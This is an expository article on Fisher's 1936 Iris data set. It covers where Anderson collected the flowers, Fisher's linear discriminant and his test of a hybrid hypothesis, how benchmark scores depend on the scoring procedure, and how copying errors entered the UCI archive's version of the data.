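# Fisher's Iris data set and the use of small classic data sets as machine learning benchmarks

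## The 150 flowers, and what a benchmark score measures

The Iris data set contains measurements of 150 iris flowers, 50 from each of three species. The British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published it in his 1936 paper *The Use of Multiple Measurements in Taxonomic Problems*, as the worked example for a new way of telling groups apart by several measurements at once. Edgar Anderson, a botanist at the Missouri Botanical Garden, had measured the flowers and let Fisher use the data. Statisticians, and later computer scientists, used it to teach and compare classification methods. The *Iris* entry in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive of data sets kept by the University of California, Irvine, lists it among the earliest data sets in the literature on classification.

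Iris is probably the best known of the classic data sets, a loose group of small, old, freely available tables that many papers use. Others contain chemical analyses of wine, medical records of Pima women, and house prices in Boston. Researchers test new classification methods on one or more of these tables and report the percentage of cases classified correctly. Readers need to know something about the cases and how the researcher obtained the percentage to interpret it properly.

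### The table

Each row describes one flower. It lists the length and width of a sepal and of a petal, in centimetres, and the species name.

In most flowers the sepals are the green outer leaves that enclose the bud, and the petals are the showy part. In irises, though, the sepals are large coloured blades that spread outward and droop, which gardeners call falls. Cook (2019), in the conference talk *Give Your Statistician Colleague Iris Bulbs for Their House Warming!*, described them as having "grown out of control". The petals, which gardeners call standards, are smaller and nearer the middle. In *Iris setosa* they are so small that a casual observer could miss them.

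*Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI* (Mardia, 2023) gives the mean of each measurement for each species. The table below shows those means, to two decimals, beside the measurements of the first flower of each species in Fisher's list.

| Species | | Sepal length | Sepal width | Petal length | Petal width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Iris setosa* | first flower | 5.1 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
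| | mean of 50 | 5.01 | 3.43 | 1.46 | 0.25 |
| *Iris versicolor* | first flower | 7.0 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| | mean of 50 | 5.94 | 2.77 | 4.26 | 1.33 |
| *Iris virginica* | first flower | 6.3 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| | mean of 50 | 6.59 | 2.97 | 5.55 | 2.03 |

The petals separate the species much better than the sepals do. Virginica has longer sepals than versicolor on average, but in many pairs the versicolor has the longer sepal, as with the first flower listed for each species. Petal length separates setosa completely, since its petals are 1.0 to 1.9 cm long and no flower of the other two species has a petal shorter than 3.0 cm. Versicolor (3.0 to 5.1 cm) and virginica (4.5 to 6.9 cm) overlap, with 21 versicolor and 16 virginica in the shared range from 4.5 to 5.1 cm. So a third of the flowers are trivial to classify, and most of the difficulty in the rest comes from a few dozen flowers.

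### Where the flowers grew

By 1935 Anderson had spent ten years measuring irises in mountain meadows, cypress swamps and English parks. He wanted to know whether the small differences between neighbouring plants build up into the differences between species. His article "The Irises of the Gaspe Peninsula", in the October 1935 bulletin of the American Iris Society, describes an especially good site between the villages of Ile Verte and Trois Pistoles in Quebec, on the south shore of the St Lawrence. Setosa covered the dry slopes, and versicolor replaced it wherever the ground was wet.

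Anderson could pick a hundred flowers from a single pasture in one day, each from a different plant. One person then measured them all in one session with the same apparatus. Anderson called the result "a few pages of singularly dry statistics", but he was plainly delighted with it, and with good reason. Because the place, day, observer and instrument were the same, a difference between the two species in the table is very likely a difference between the plants. *The Species Problem in Iris* (Anderson, 1936) gives the count as 50 plants of each species.

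That accounts for 100 of the 150 flowers, but the virginica came from somewhere else. Fisher writes that the setosa and versicolor grew together in one colony, and later warns that the virginica did not come from it, "a circumstance which might considerably disturb both the mean values and their variabilities". Anderson's survey recorded virginica, a southern plant, from Virginia down the Atlantic coast and, in a second variety, from the Great Lakes region to Texas and Alabama. Versicolor grows alongside each of the other two species in different parts of its range, but Anderson reported that the three do not grow together anywhere in nature, so a single Quebec pasture could not have supplied them all.

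The colony that supplied the virginica is harder to identify. Anderson measured many colonies, and the 1936 monograph gives average flower shapes for 31 of them. As Mardia points out, neither that monograph nor the 1935 article contains the full table that Fisher printed, so readers cannot look up the colony there. Unwin and Kleinman investigated the question in "The Iris data set: In search of the source of virginica", published in the magazine *Significance* in 2021. Mardia writes that they "seem to have recently traced the source", but does not name the place.

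Many descriptions of the data wrongly say that all 150 flowers came from the Gaspé Peninsula. The abstract of *Palmer Archipelago Penguins Data in the palmerpenguins R Package* (Horst, Hill and Gorman, 2022), which offers penguin measurements as a replacement for Iris, says that Anderson collected them all there. Most users of the statistical language R get the table from a copy built into the software. Its help page, the R Project's *Edgar Anderson's Iris Data*, cites only the 1935 article for the collecting. That article covers only setosa and versicolor, and the page does not mention that virginica came from elsewhere. This easy mistake hides the fact that versicolor and virginica, the only two species in the table that are hard to tell apart, were collected at different sites.

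### From flowers to a score

A classifier is a rule that assigns a case to one of several classes based on its measurements. For example, a classifier for irises might include the rule "if the petal is shorter than 2.5 cm, the flower is setosa." A classification method derives the classifier from training data, which are cases whose class is already known. Fisher's method produces a linear discriminant, a weighted sum of the four measurements. Its weights separate the species' average sums as far as possible relative to the spread within each species. The method then assigns a flower to the species whose average sum is closest to the flower's own.

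Resubstitution accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the same flowers used to train it, and it tends to overstate how well the classifier will do on new ones. The nearest-neighbour method, for example, stores all the training flowers and gives each flower it classifies the species of the stored one whose four measurements are closest. Its resubstitution accuracy on the Iris data is 150 out of 150, because the closest match to each flower is itself (or, in one case, another flower of the same species with identical measurements). The method would still score perfectly if the measurements had nothing to do with the species, as long as no two flowers of different species had identical measurements.

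The 107th flower in the list is a small virginica with a sepal of 4.9 by 2.5 cm and a petal of 4.5 by 1.7 cm. The method classifies it correctly when it is among the stored flowers. When it is removed, the closest of the remaining 149 flowers is a versicolor with a sepal of 5.4 by 3.0 cm and a petal of 4.5 by 1.5 cm, so the method gives the wrong answer. Only the second result is evidence of how the method would do on a new flower.

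Researchers therefore keep some cases, called the test set, out of training and use them only to measure accuracy. With 150 flowers, a test set of 50 leaves only 100 for training and gives only a coarse measurement. Cross-validation is the usual compromise. In its ten-part form, the researcher splits the flowers into ten groups of 15, trains on nine groups, tests on the one left out, and repeats this until every group has been tested. Every flower is used for both training and testing, but never in the same round. Removing flower 107 and classifying it from the other 149 was one step of the extreme version, which has 150 groups of one flower each.

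The choice of scoring procedure can matter as much as the choice of method. Mardia classified the Iris flowers from their two sepal measurements alone, by four methods, and reported resubstitution counts, which score each method on the flowers it was trained on. Fisher's discriminant got 117 of 150 right, a decision tree (a sequence of yes-or-no cuts on single measurements) 119, and a maximum likelihood rule 120. A kernel classifier, which classifies each point mainly by the flowers close to it, got 127. The kernel classifier may be the best of the four, but it is also the most like nearest neighbour, and so stands to gain the most from being scored on its training flowers. A lead of seven flowers under resubstitution is therefore not enough to show that it is the best. The same caution applies, less strongly, to Mardia's result for a linear discriminant on all four measurements, which misclassifies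 two of the 150 flowers. This discriminant has too few adjustable weights to memorise many individual flowers, so its score on new ones is probably not much lower.

A benchmark is a fixed data set and a fixed scoring rule that people use to compare methods. If one paper reports 98% on Iris from resubstitution and another reports 98% from cross-validation, the two figures are not comparable, even though the flowers are the same.

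### Three senses of "generalise"

Accuracy on the 150 flowers matters mainly as evidence of how a method would perform on other data. That data could be new cases from the same source, cases from another source, or other problems altogether. People use "generalise" for all three, but evidence for one can be very weak evidence for another.

A benchmark score can estimate how well a classifier would do on new cases from the same source. For Iris, these would be another 50 flowers of each species, picked by Anderson from the same colonies in the same week. A test set or cross-validation can provide this estimate because the held-out flowers are in effect a random part of the same harvest. This is the usual textbook interpretation of a score, and its statistics are well understood. The Iris source is peculiar, though, because it combines equal numbers of three species, two from a Quebec pasture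 and one from a colony elsewhere, in a mixture that no one would find in the field.

**Cases from another source.** A rule from Fisher's table might not work on irises from a different swamp. Anderson's monograph is unusually good evidence on this because it compares dozens of colonies, and it reports striking differences between colony averages even within one region. Two swamps in the same Michigan township could differ as much as the Atlantic and Mississippi Valley varieties of virginica do. The differences were fairly stable from year to year, and plants kept their characteristic size and shape when Anderson moved them to a garden, so the differences are mostly inherited and more careful measuring would not remove them. The setosa in the table belongs to a dwarf eastern variety, *canadensis*, which Anderson took to be the remnant of a population that the ice age nearly wiped out. Some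 Alaskan setosa are far larger. Measurements from pressed flowers are also a problem, because virginica shrivels so badly that Anderson called petal and sepal dimensions from dried specimens "completely unreliable".

Anderson, however, concluded after years of measuring that variation within versicolor or virginica is of a different order from the gap between them, and he counted petal and sepal dimensions among the best characters for telling the living plants apart. His monograph also allows a rough check of Fisher's sample. It gives the sepal as mostly 1.4 times the length of the petal in living versicolor and 1.2 times in virginica, and the means in Fisher's table give 1.39 and 1.19. The 100 flowers therefore look typical of their species in this proportion at least, though Anderson's general figures may rest partly on the same plants. Together, the two sets of facts suggest to me that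 a rule built on proportions should generalize better than one built on absolute size.

A direct test would need measurements of new flowers. *Anderson Iris Data 1928*, a self-published web page, proposes using data on versicolor and virginica from many other colonies as a substitute, which its author reconstructed from summary tables that Anderson published in 1928. The idea is sound, but the tables give only counts within size ranges, separately for each measurement, so the author had to fill in the individual values and guess which petal went with which sepal. Data like that can't properly test a classifier that weighs four measurements of one flower against each other.

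A rule for classifying irises is no use on medical records or photographs, but the comparison between methods might carry over. The number of flowers hardly matters for testing this, because a thousand more irises would establish which method is best on irises but would still be only one problem. Not Stats Chat's blog post *The 'iris' data* (2016) argues that Iris is an especially bad choice of problem, because small tables with few measurements and well-separated groups are a very poor guide to large ones with many measurements. The post presents this as obvious and gives no data to support it. The claim is plausible, but finding out how much the rankings of methods change from one data set to another requires testing them on many data sets.

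Most users of the benchmark care about this last sense. Hardly anyone who reports an accuracy on Iris has irises to identify. Anderson did not need a classifier either, since he could recognise virginica in the field by the bright yellow patch on its sepal. Fisher wanted the measurements for a question about the ancestry of versicolor.

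## What Fisher computed in 1936, and the question he was answering

In *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems* (1936), Fisher did two calculations with the iris measurements. He first found the weighted sum that best separates setosa from versicolor, the two species from the Quebec pasture. He then added virginica and tested whether versicolor lies where a hybrid of the other two should. Most people who use the data set today know only a version of the first calculation, extended to three species.

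### Weights that separate two species

Call the measurements x1 (sepal length), x2 (sepal width), x3 (petal length) and x4 (petal width). A linear discriminant turns them into one number per flower:

X = w1x1 + w2x2 + w3x3 + w4x4

Fisher chose the weights that maximise the difference between the two species' means of X, divided by the standard deviation of X within species. Maximising the difference alone would not work, because doubling every weight doubles the difference without making any flower easier to classify.

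The answer depends on the list of differences between the species' means, d, and the within-species covariance matrix, S. S is a four-by-four table whose diagonal holds the variance of each measurement within a species. The other entries are covariances, which are average products of two measurements' deviations from their species means. A covariance is positive when flowers with a large value of one measurement tend to have a large value of the other.

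Suppose we raise one weight, wi, very slightly. The difference between the means of X grows at the rate di, and the variance of X grows at a rate proportional to the covariance between xi and X, which is the i-th entry of Sw. If one measurement offered more difference per unit of added variance than another, we could improve the ratio by shifting weight towards it. At the best weights no such improvement remains, so di divided by the i-th entry of Sw must be the same for all four measurements. In other words Sw is proportional to d, and multiplying both sides by the inverse of S gives

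w = S⁻¹d

up to a constant that has no effect on the classification. Mardia reproduces a textbook version by C. R. Rao, one of Fisher's doctoral students, who differentiates the squared difference divided by the variance and gets the same equations. The derivation nowhere assumes that the measurements follow a normal distribution.

If the measurements were uncorrelated within a species, each weight would be the difference in means divided by the variance. In real flowers the measurements are correlated, which can change the weights a lot.

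### The calculation with two measurements

Versicolor and virginica, the pair that is hard to tell apart, can be compared on sepal length and petal length alone. On average, virginica's sepals are 0.652 cm longer and its petals 1.292 cm longer. Averaged over the two species, the variance is 0.335 for sepal length and 0.263 for petal length, and the covariance is 0.243. The correlation is therefore about 0.8, since a big flower has both long sepals and long petals.

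To invert a two-by-two matrix, swap the diagonal entries, change the sign of the other two, and divide everything by the determinant. Here the determinant is 0.335 × 0.263 − 0.243² = 0.0291, and the weights are

- sepal length: (0.263 × 0.652 − 0.243 × 1.292) / 0.0291 = −4.9
- petal length: (0.335 × 1.292 − 0.243 × 0.652) / 0.0291 = 9.4

Sepal length gets a negative weight even though virginica has the longer sepals. Rescaled, the discriminant is petal length minus 0.52 times sepal length. A petal may be long because the flower is a virginica or just because the flower is large, and subtracting about half the sepal length removes much of the effect of size.

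Sepal length alone separates the two means by 1.1 standard deviations, and petal length alone by 2.5. Adding the two lengths together gives a separation of 1.9, which is less than petal length alone. The discriminant gives 3.0 with the two lengths and 3.8 with all four measurements.

Flower 107, the small virginica that the nearest-neighbour method misclassifies, is an example of this effect. Its petal is 4.5 cm long, close to the versicolor average, but its sepal is only 4.9 cm long, so its score is 1.95. That is closer to the virginica mean of 2.13 than to the versicolor mean of 1.17, so the discriminant classifies it correctly.

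### Fisher's first result

Fisher did the same with four measurements on setosa and versicolor, which means solving four equations in four unknowns. Scaled so that the first weight is 1, his discriminant is

X = x1 + 5.90x2 − 7.13x3 − 10.10x4

Setosa averages 12.3 on this scale and versicolor −21.5, a gap of 10.2 within-species standard deviations. A flower would have to lie about five standard deviations from its own species' mean to fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. If the scores are normally distributed, this happens to fewer than one flower in a million.

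Taxonomists did not need this calculation to separate setosa from versicolor. Petal length alone puts the same two means 7.9 standard deviations apart, and nobody confuses the plants. The pair served as a clean numerical example, and Fisher used it again two years later. *The statistical utilization of multiple measurements* (Fisher, 1938) showed that ordinary multiple regression gives weights proportional to the discriminant's. The regression uses the four measurements to predict a value set to ½ for every flower of one species and −½ for every flower of the other. For setosa and versicolor, it accounts for 96% of the variation in the assigned values.

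In his 1938 paper, Fisher also connected the discriminant to work by Harold Hotelling and P. C. Mahalanobis. Hotelling had devised a test of whether two groups differ on several measurements, and Mahalanobis had devised a measure of how far apart they are. The discriminant gives the direction in which the groups differ most. Fisher then worked out how precisely the iris measurements determine that direction. At the 1% level, his test rejects any other weighted sum whose within-species correlation with the best one is below about 0.998. This correlation equals the other sum's separation divided by the best separation, so the test would reject a sum that separates the two samples 99% as well as Fisher's.

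### Where versicolor came from

Anderson posed the botanical question of how versicolor arose. Small differences within a species did not seem to add up to the gap between versicolor and virginica, so he looked for another explanation. The chromosome counts suggested that versicolor came from a cross between setosa and virginica. Anderson gives 38 for setosa, 70 to 72 for virginica and 108 for versicolor, which is the sum of 38 and 70.

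An ordinary hybrid gets half of each parent's chromosomes, here 19 and 35, for a total of 54. Such a plant is usually sterile, because chromosomes from unlike parents do not pair properly when it makes pollen and egg cells. Occasionally, a cell copies its chromosomes and then fails to divide. A shoot that grows from that cell has two copies of each chromosome, so they can pair, and the hybrid becomes fertile and breeds true. Anderson called this amphidiploidy; the broader modern term is allopolyploidy. His model case was *Primula kewensis*, a sterile greenhouse primrose with 9 pairs of chromosomes that sometimes produced fertile flowers. The fertile offspring had 18 pairs.

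Virginica's chromosomes tended to associate in fours, which suggested to Anderson that virginica was itself an old hybrid of this kind, with twice the usual number of chromosome sets. A doubled hybrid of setosa and virginica would then have, in his words, "two doses" of virginica and one of setosa, so it should resemble virginica more than setosa by a definite amount.

Anderson's best evidence was a prediction about a plant he had not seen. Versicolor lay between the other two species in almost every character he compared, but three of its characters did not fit the local setosa. His theory therefore required a setosa parent with several flowering branches, flower stalks longer than the bracts (the small leaves below the flower), and brown, papery bracts. Anderson went through dried specimens from elsewhere and found eight with this combination. They were his only specimens from central Alaska,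 which had bordered the ice sheet and where a relative of the lost ancestor might well have survived. He named them as a new variety, *interior*.

He also offered an explanation for why white flowers were rare. If albinism is recessive and appears once in 5,000 plants in a species with one set of genes, it would appear once in 25 million plants in a species with two independent sets, and once in 125 billion in a species with three. In years of searching and asking, Anderson found three albinos of virginica and no pure albino of versicolor. The one-in-5,000 figure was invented, so this argument is much weaker than the one based on the Alaskan specimens.

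### The coefficients −5, 1 and 4

Fisher reasoned that if the effects of genes add up, the two doses should put versicolor's mean two thirds of the way from setosa's to virginica's. With setosa at 0 on a line, versicolor at 2 and virginica at 3, the average position is 5/3, and the deviations from it are −5/3, 1/3 and 4/3. Multiplied by three, they are −5, 1 and 4.

He used these numbers to combine the species' means into a single list of differences, −5 times setosa plus versicolor plus 4 times virginica, which took the place of d. Fisher did not explain this step. Mardia says that no later researcher did either, and supplies a justification. If the means lie at those positions along some line, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows which coefficients give the largest combined difference. Among all sets of three that add up to zero and have the same sum of squares, it is the set proportional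 to the positions' deviations from their average. The hypothesis therefore fixes the coefficients in advance, and the data are used only to find the weights of the measurements.

The covariance matrix changes as well. Coefficients enter a variance squared, so S becomes 25 times setosa's matrix plus versicolor's plus 16 times virginica's. Solving as before gives

X = −3.31x1 − 2.76x2 + 8.87x3 + 9.39x4

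Mardia calls this the genetic discriminant. The paper prints the last weight as 9.93, evidently a misprint for 9.39, since only 9.39 reproduces the reported species means of −10.8 for setosa, 22.9 for versicolor and 38.2 for virginica.

### How well the two-thirds hypothesis fits

On this scale the two-thirds point is 21.9, and versicolor's mean is 22.9. Fisher measured the departure as three times versicolor's mean, minus twice virginica's, minus setosa's, which would be zero if the hypothesis held exactly. He got 3.07 with a standard error of 2.20, a departure of 1.4 standard errors, which is well within what chance produces. Fisher noted that the test was only approximate because the weights came from the same flowers, but a correction did not change the conclusion. In the passage that Not Stats Chat quotes, he called the differences "remarkably closely in the ratio 2 : 1" and thought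 virginica's influence was slightly stronger than expected.

The result is not significant, but the sample was large enough to be informative. Mardia's 95% interval for the departure runs from −1.33 to 7.47, which puts versicolor between about 66% and 72% of the way from setosa to virginica. An equal mixture of the two parents would be at 50%, far outside that range.

Cook describes a simpler procedure, in which Fisher finds the discriminant for setosa and versicolor and then places virginica on it. Fisher's coefficients show that he used a different procedure in his section on the hybrid hypothesis, but the simpler one puts versicolor 70% of the way from setosa to virginica, so the choice of procedure hardly changes the result.

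The fit is worse when the four measurements are taken separately. The table below compares versicolor's mean with the two-thirds point for each one, calculated from the means and variances of Fisher's data.

| | Two-thirds point (cm) | Versicolor mean (cm) | Departure in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepal length | 6.06 | 5.94 | −1.3 |
| Sepal width | 3.13 | 2.77 | −6.3 |
| Petal length | 4.19 | 4.26 | +0.8 |
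| Petal width | 1.43 | 1.33 | −2.8 |

Taken literally, for all four measurements at once, the two-thirds rule is false for these flowers, and it fails badly for sepal width. Versicolor's sepals are narrower on average than those of either supposed parent, and Fisher acknowledged that versicolor was not intermediate in this respect. In the discriminant, the shortfall in sepal width moves versicolor towards virginica, and the shortfall in petal width moves it back by almost the same amount. Mardia states the hypothesis for all four means and accepts it, but Fisher's test checks only one weighted sum of them.

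I don't think this weakens the hybrid theory much, because the flowers were imperfect stand-ins for the parents. The setosa came from the dwarf Gulf of St Lawrence variety, which Anderson had ruled out as the ancestor, and the virginica came from a different colony. The assumption that the genes' effects on length add together is also doubtful. If they multiplied instead, the expected petal length would be 3.56 cm, much further from the observed 4.26 cm. Given these problems, the measurements fit Fisher's 2:1 ratio better than one would expect, and some of the agreement is probably luck.

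### The DNA evidence

Petal measurements could not establish whether *Iris versicolor* came from two parent species, since a species can be intermediate in size for many reasons. In *Parental origin and genome evolution in the allopolyploid Iris versicolor*, Lim, Matyasek and colleagues (2007) examined its chromosomes using genomic in situ hybridization. In this method, researchers label the whole DNA of one species with a dye and let it bind to another plant's chromosomes. The DNA binds best to chromosomes with closely matching sequences, so the dye shows which parent each chromosome came from. The team found that versicolor has the sum of the two parental chromosome sets, as Anderson had proposed.

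They also used narrower probes for ribosomal DNA, the repeated genes for the RNA in a cell's protein-making machinery. One method marked where these genes sit on the chromosomes, and another, Southern hybridization, compared the structure of the repeats. In versicolor, every copy of one family of these genes, 18-26S, comes from virginica, and the setosa copies are gone. The other family, 5S, comes from both parents, but one of the two sites expected from setosa is missing. Lim and colleagues interpret the losses as an early stage in a doubled genome's return to behaving like an ordinary one.

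The probes covered ribosomal genes, which are no guide to what happened to the genes for petal size, and the excess Fisher found was within sampling error. The missing setosa genes therefore do not support his remark about virginica's slightly stronger influence.

### How many flowers the discriminant gets right

Fisher drew histograms of his discriminant for the three species but never counted how many flowers it would misclassify. Mardia counted them by assigning each flower to the species with the nearest mean score, then counted the errors for several other rules. All these counts are resubstitution counts, meaning each rule was tested on the same flowers used to fit it.

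| Rule | Versicolor taken for virginica | Virginica taken for versicolor | Setosa taken for versicolor | Total errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic discriminant | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| First canonical variate | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Sepal and petal areas | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Two sepal-to-petal ratios | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Anderson's index | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |

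The first canonical variate is the later, standard extension of Fisher's method to more than two groups. It separates all three species as far as possible without any hypothesis about where they lie. It misclassifies two flowers, numbers 73 and 84 in the list, while the genetic discriminant misclassifies 71 and 84. Maximum likelihood assigns a flower to the species under which its measurements would be most probable, assuming normal distributions with a shared covariance matrix. It makes one more error than the genetic discriminant, on flower 134, a virginica that the genetic discriminant classifies correctly by a margin of 0.14 on a scale where the standard deviation within virginica is 4.3.

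Anderson's index is sepal length divided by petal length, plus sepal width divided by petal width. He devised it to compare colonies of versicolor and virginica with colonies of their hybrids, and never offered it as a rule for separating three species. Mardia's scoring method also caused the four setosa errors. Setosa's narrow petals make the second ratio vary widely and the species' mean index very high, so its lowest-scoring flowers are closer to versicolor's mean than to setosa's. Yet every setosa in the table scores above 8 and every versicolor below 5. A cutoff anywhere between those values would produce seven errors, all between versicolor and virginica.

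The two rules in the middle of the table help show whether shape or size is the better guide. The rule based on ratios ignores a flower's overall size and makes eight errors on these flowers, while the rule based on areas keeps size and makes four. These counts can't show whether areas would also do better on flowers from other colonies.

Fisher needed to assume a normal distribution only for error probabilities and the significance test. Mardia checked this assumption with two statistics he had introduced in 1970. One measures skewness, or lopsidedness, in all four measurements together, and is zero for a normal distribution. The other measures kurtosis, which reflects how much of the spread comes from extreme cases, and is 24 for a normal distribution in four dimensions.

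| | Setosa | Versicolor | Virginica | Expected if normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skewness | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Skewness test statistic (5% limit 31.41) | 25.7 | 25.2 | 26.3 | 20 |
| Kurtosis | 26.5 | 22.9 | 24.3 | 24 |
| Kurtosis test statistic (5% limit 1.96) | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | near 0 |

None of the six results is significant, and Mardia concludes that the assumption of normality was justified. It would be fairer to say that the data are close enough to normal. Anderson recorded petal width to the nearest millimetre, and in setosa it takes only six values, with 29 of the 50 flowers at exactly 0.2 cm. That distribution isn't normal, and the test fails to detect this partly because 50 flowers are too few to reveal moderate departures. The species also differ in spread, with standard deviations on the genetic discriminant of 2.4 for setosa, 4.2 for versicolor and 4.3 for virginica.

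The approximation works well for the difficult pair, versicolor and virginica. Two normal distributions with equal spread and means 3.8 standard deviations apart overlap enough to put about 3 flowers in 100 on the wrong side of the boundary. The best rules in Mardia's comparison misclassify two or three of the 100 flowers from these species. No rule can beat the linear discriminant on average when classes are normal with equal covariance matrices, and these two species come fairly close to that condition.

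### Whether identification was ever the point

Thomas Lumley, the statistician who writes Not Stats Chat, argues that the usual classroom exercise misrepresents this history. Teachers hand out the table as real data and ask for a rule to identify future irises. Lumley calls this "pseudocontext", a realistic setting attached to a task that nobody in that setting had. Anderson and Fisher used the measurements to test the hybrid hypothesis, and irises could be identified without them. Cook writes that "the task was never to distinguish between all three species". Cornman (2006), in a thesis on American irises, also writes that Anderson collected the data to show versicolor's position between its presumed parents.

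Lumley is right about Anderson but less clearly right about Fisher. Using the table to teach discrimination is closer to Fisher's purpose than Lumley allows. Fisher opened the 1938 paper by saying that a discriminant function could separate any chosen classes, and his examples were species, the two sexes, and plants that give "more or less desirable progeny". A plant breeder choosing which seedlings to keep does want a rule for future cases. In a later note that Mardia quotes, Fisher said he had written the 1936 paper to work through "a practical numerical example arising in plant taxonomy". By his own account, the irises were partly there to demonstrate a general method, and he did estimate how often the rule for setosa and versicolor would misclassify a flower.

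Of the three species, Fisher set out to discriminate only between setosa and versicolor. He never looked for the best rule to separate versicolor from virginica, the only pair that modern classifiers confuse. The discriminant that happens to separate these two species well came from a hypothesis about their ancestry.

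## How a printed table became a standard test file

Fisher's table fits on one printed page and holds 600 measurements. Until the late 1980s, most people who wanted to analyze it by computer had to type the numbers in, from the 1936 paper or from someone else's copy. Then a graduate student in California put it in a public archive, and software makers built it into their programs. Far more people could now use the table, but some of them got versions containing earlier copyists' mistakes.

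### From the page to the archive

By the early 1970s researchers were using the table in pattern recognition, the branch of engineering that gets machines to sort signals and images into classes. The UCI archive's notes on the data, which CoCalc's *Iris Plants Database* reproduces, list a few of its many past uses. G. W. Gates tested a nearest-neighbour method on the flowers in 1972 and B. V. Dasarathy tested another in 1980, both with very low error rates. Richard Duda and Peter Hart used the data in *Pattern Classification and Scene Analysis* (1973), a standard textbook of the field. So years before the archive existed, researchers knew that ordinary methods would classify nearly all the flowers correctly.

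Statisticians had their own copies of the table. Richard Johnson and Dean Wichern printed it in their textbook on multivariate analysis, and David Andrews and Agnes Herzberg made it the first chapter of *Data*, a 1985 collection of data sets. *The New S Language* (1988), the manual for S, the statistical language from which R descends, also included it. R still includes the S version, named iris3, alongside the more familiar one.

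David Aha founded the UCI archive in 1987, while he was a PhD student at Irvine. He wanted a place where researchers in supervised learning, which means learning from cases whose class is already known, could share data sets and descriptions of them. In a UCI news story (2019), he recalled starting with a few data sets that a fellow student, Jeff Schlimmer, had gathered, and waiting to publicise the archive until it had at least 25.

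Aha wrote in *Summary and List of Correspondents* that the archive was for people who wanted to "compare and contrast" their algorithms with results already in the literature, so he collected databases that published papers had already mentioned. This rule favoured the Iris table, which had fifty years of publications behind it.

Michael Marshall of NASA's Ames Research Center donated the Iris file in July 1988. That year Peter Cheeseman's group, also at Ames, reported that its program AutoClass II had found three classes in the flowers by itself. The donation may have been a by-product of that work.

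Aha (1990) listed 48 databases that March, totalling less than six megabytes. Iris was number 16, with the remark "simple database". It was also one of the most convenient, being among only four entries whose documentation Aha marked as complete without reservation. Many of the others had missing values, and researchers had to request three medical data sets from Ljubljana specially. Anyone could fetch the Iris file over the internet, using "anonymous" as both user name and password. People without a connection could ask for a magnetic tape. The first entry in Aha's *List of Transactions*, from October 1989, concerns a tape lost in the post.

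Aha also planned to rate each database's difficulty by the number of nodes (artificial neurons) a neural network needed to learn it. The current UCI Machine Learning Repository entry for Iris has no such rating, though it calls the data "an exceedingly simple domain".

The archive grew steadily. The Pima diabetes data arrived on 9 May 1990, according to Merz, Murphy and Aha's log, *Receiving Dates for New Databases and Domain Theories*. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) notes that researchers have since used them thousands of times as a "toy" classification task. The university later opened a separate archive for very large data sets, the UCI KDD Archive, which its librarians had merged into the main one by July 2009. In October 2019 the collection had 469 data sets and more than 38,000 citations since 1998.

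### Errors in the copies

In the late 1990s, James Bezdek and several colleagues were writing a book on pattern recognition when they noticed that two textbooks gave different petal lengths for the same flower. *Will the Real Iris Data Please Stand Up?* (Bezdek, Keller and colleagues, 1999) reports that the petal of flower 90, a versicolor, is 4.0 cm long in Fisher's paper and in Johnson and Wichern, but 5.0 cm long in Y. T. Chien's *Interactive Pattern Recognition* (1978).

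One wrong digit can change how a flower is classified. On the discriminant built from sepal and petal length, versicolor averages 1.17 and virginica 2.13. Flower 90 scores 1.14 with the correct measurements and 2.14 with those in Chien's book, so the misprint makes a typical versicolor look like a typical virginica. Fisher's genetic discriminant also misclassifies the misprinted flower, but only narrowly. A researcher using Chien's table could therefore report one more error than someone using the same method on a correct table. The better rules in Mardia's comparison differ by only one or two errors.

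Bezdek and colleagues downloaded the UCI file on 7 September 1998 and found errors in two rows, both for setosa flowers. The table below shows these rows alongside the one for flower 10, which is correct in both versions.

| Flower | Fisher's table (cm) | UCI file (cm) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4.9, 3.1, 1.5, 0.1 | 4.9, 3.1, 1.5, 0.1 |
| 35 | 4.9, 3.1, 1.5, **0.2** | 4.9, 3.1, 1.5, **0.1** |
| 38 | 4.9, **3.6**, **1.4**, 0.1 | 4.9, **3.1**, **1.5**, 0.1 |

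The three wrong numbers give flowers 10, 35 and 38 identical measurements. Three unrelated typos would be unlikely to do that, so somebody probably repeated a row by accident.

Identical rows are a problem for testing because a test flower can have an exact duplicate in the training data. In random ten-part cross-validation, flower 10 has at least one duplicate among the training flowers more than 99% of the time. A nearest-neighbour method can then classify it correctly just by finding the duplicate. This has almost no effect on accuracy scores here, because flower 10 and its two duplicates are all setosa, the easy species. Fisher's own table also has an identical pair, flowers 102 and 143, which are virginica with petals in the range where the two difficult species overlap. This pair doesn't change the nearest-neighbour score, because the next closest flower to both is another virginica.

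The wrong rows have a more visible effect on clustering, the grouping of flowers without using the species names. The k-means method divides cases into a chosen number of groups to minimise the sum of squared distances to the group centres. For three groups, the smallest sum is 78.85 on Fisher's table and 78.94 on the UCI file. A reported improvement of 0.1% over an earlier result may therefore come only from using a different copy of the data.

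Bezdek and colleagues also knew of several papers whose authors had multiplied every value by ten to get whole numbers, then discussed the result as if it were the original data. Multiplying by ten converts the measurements to millimetres, the unit openly used in the copy built into the commercial package SAS. Nearest-neighbour and linear discriminant rules give the same answers in either unit, but the k-means sum becomes 7,885, and a kernel classifier set to count flowers within a fixed distance will behave quite differently.

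The same group estimated that perhaps a thousand papers had used the Iris data by 1999. They tried to work out which version had been used for the published results they discussed in their book, but found this "nearly impossible", so they wrote "Iris (?)" wherever they were unsure.

### Which copy people get now

Bezdek and colleagues expected UCI to fix the file. The librarians instead left it unchanged and added a note, which is still there, giving the correct values and crediting them to another user, Steve Chadwick. They also put a corrected copy, bezdekIris.data, next to the old file. The archive's server log for April 2018 (UCI, 2018) records 151,954 requests for the old file and 9,208 for the corrected one.

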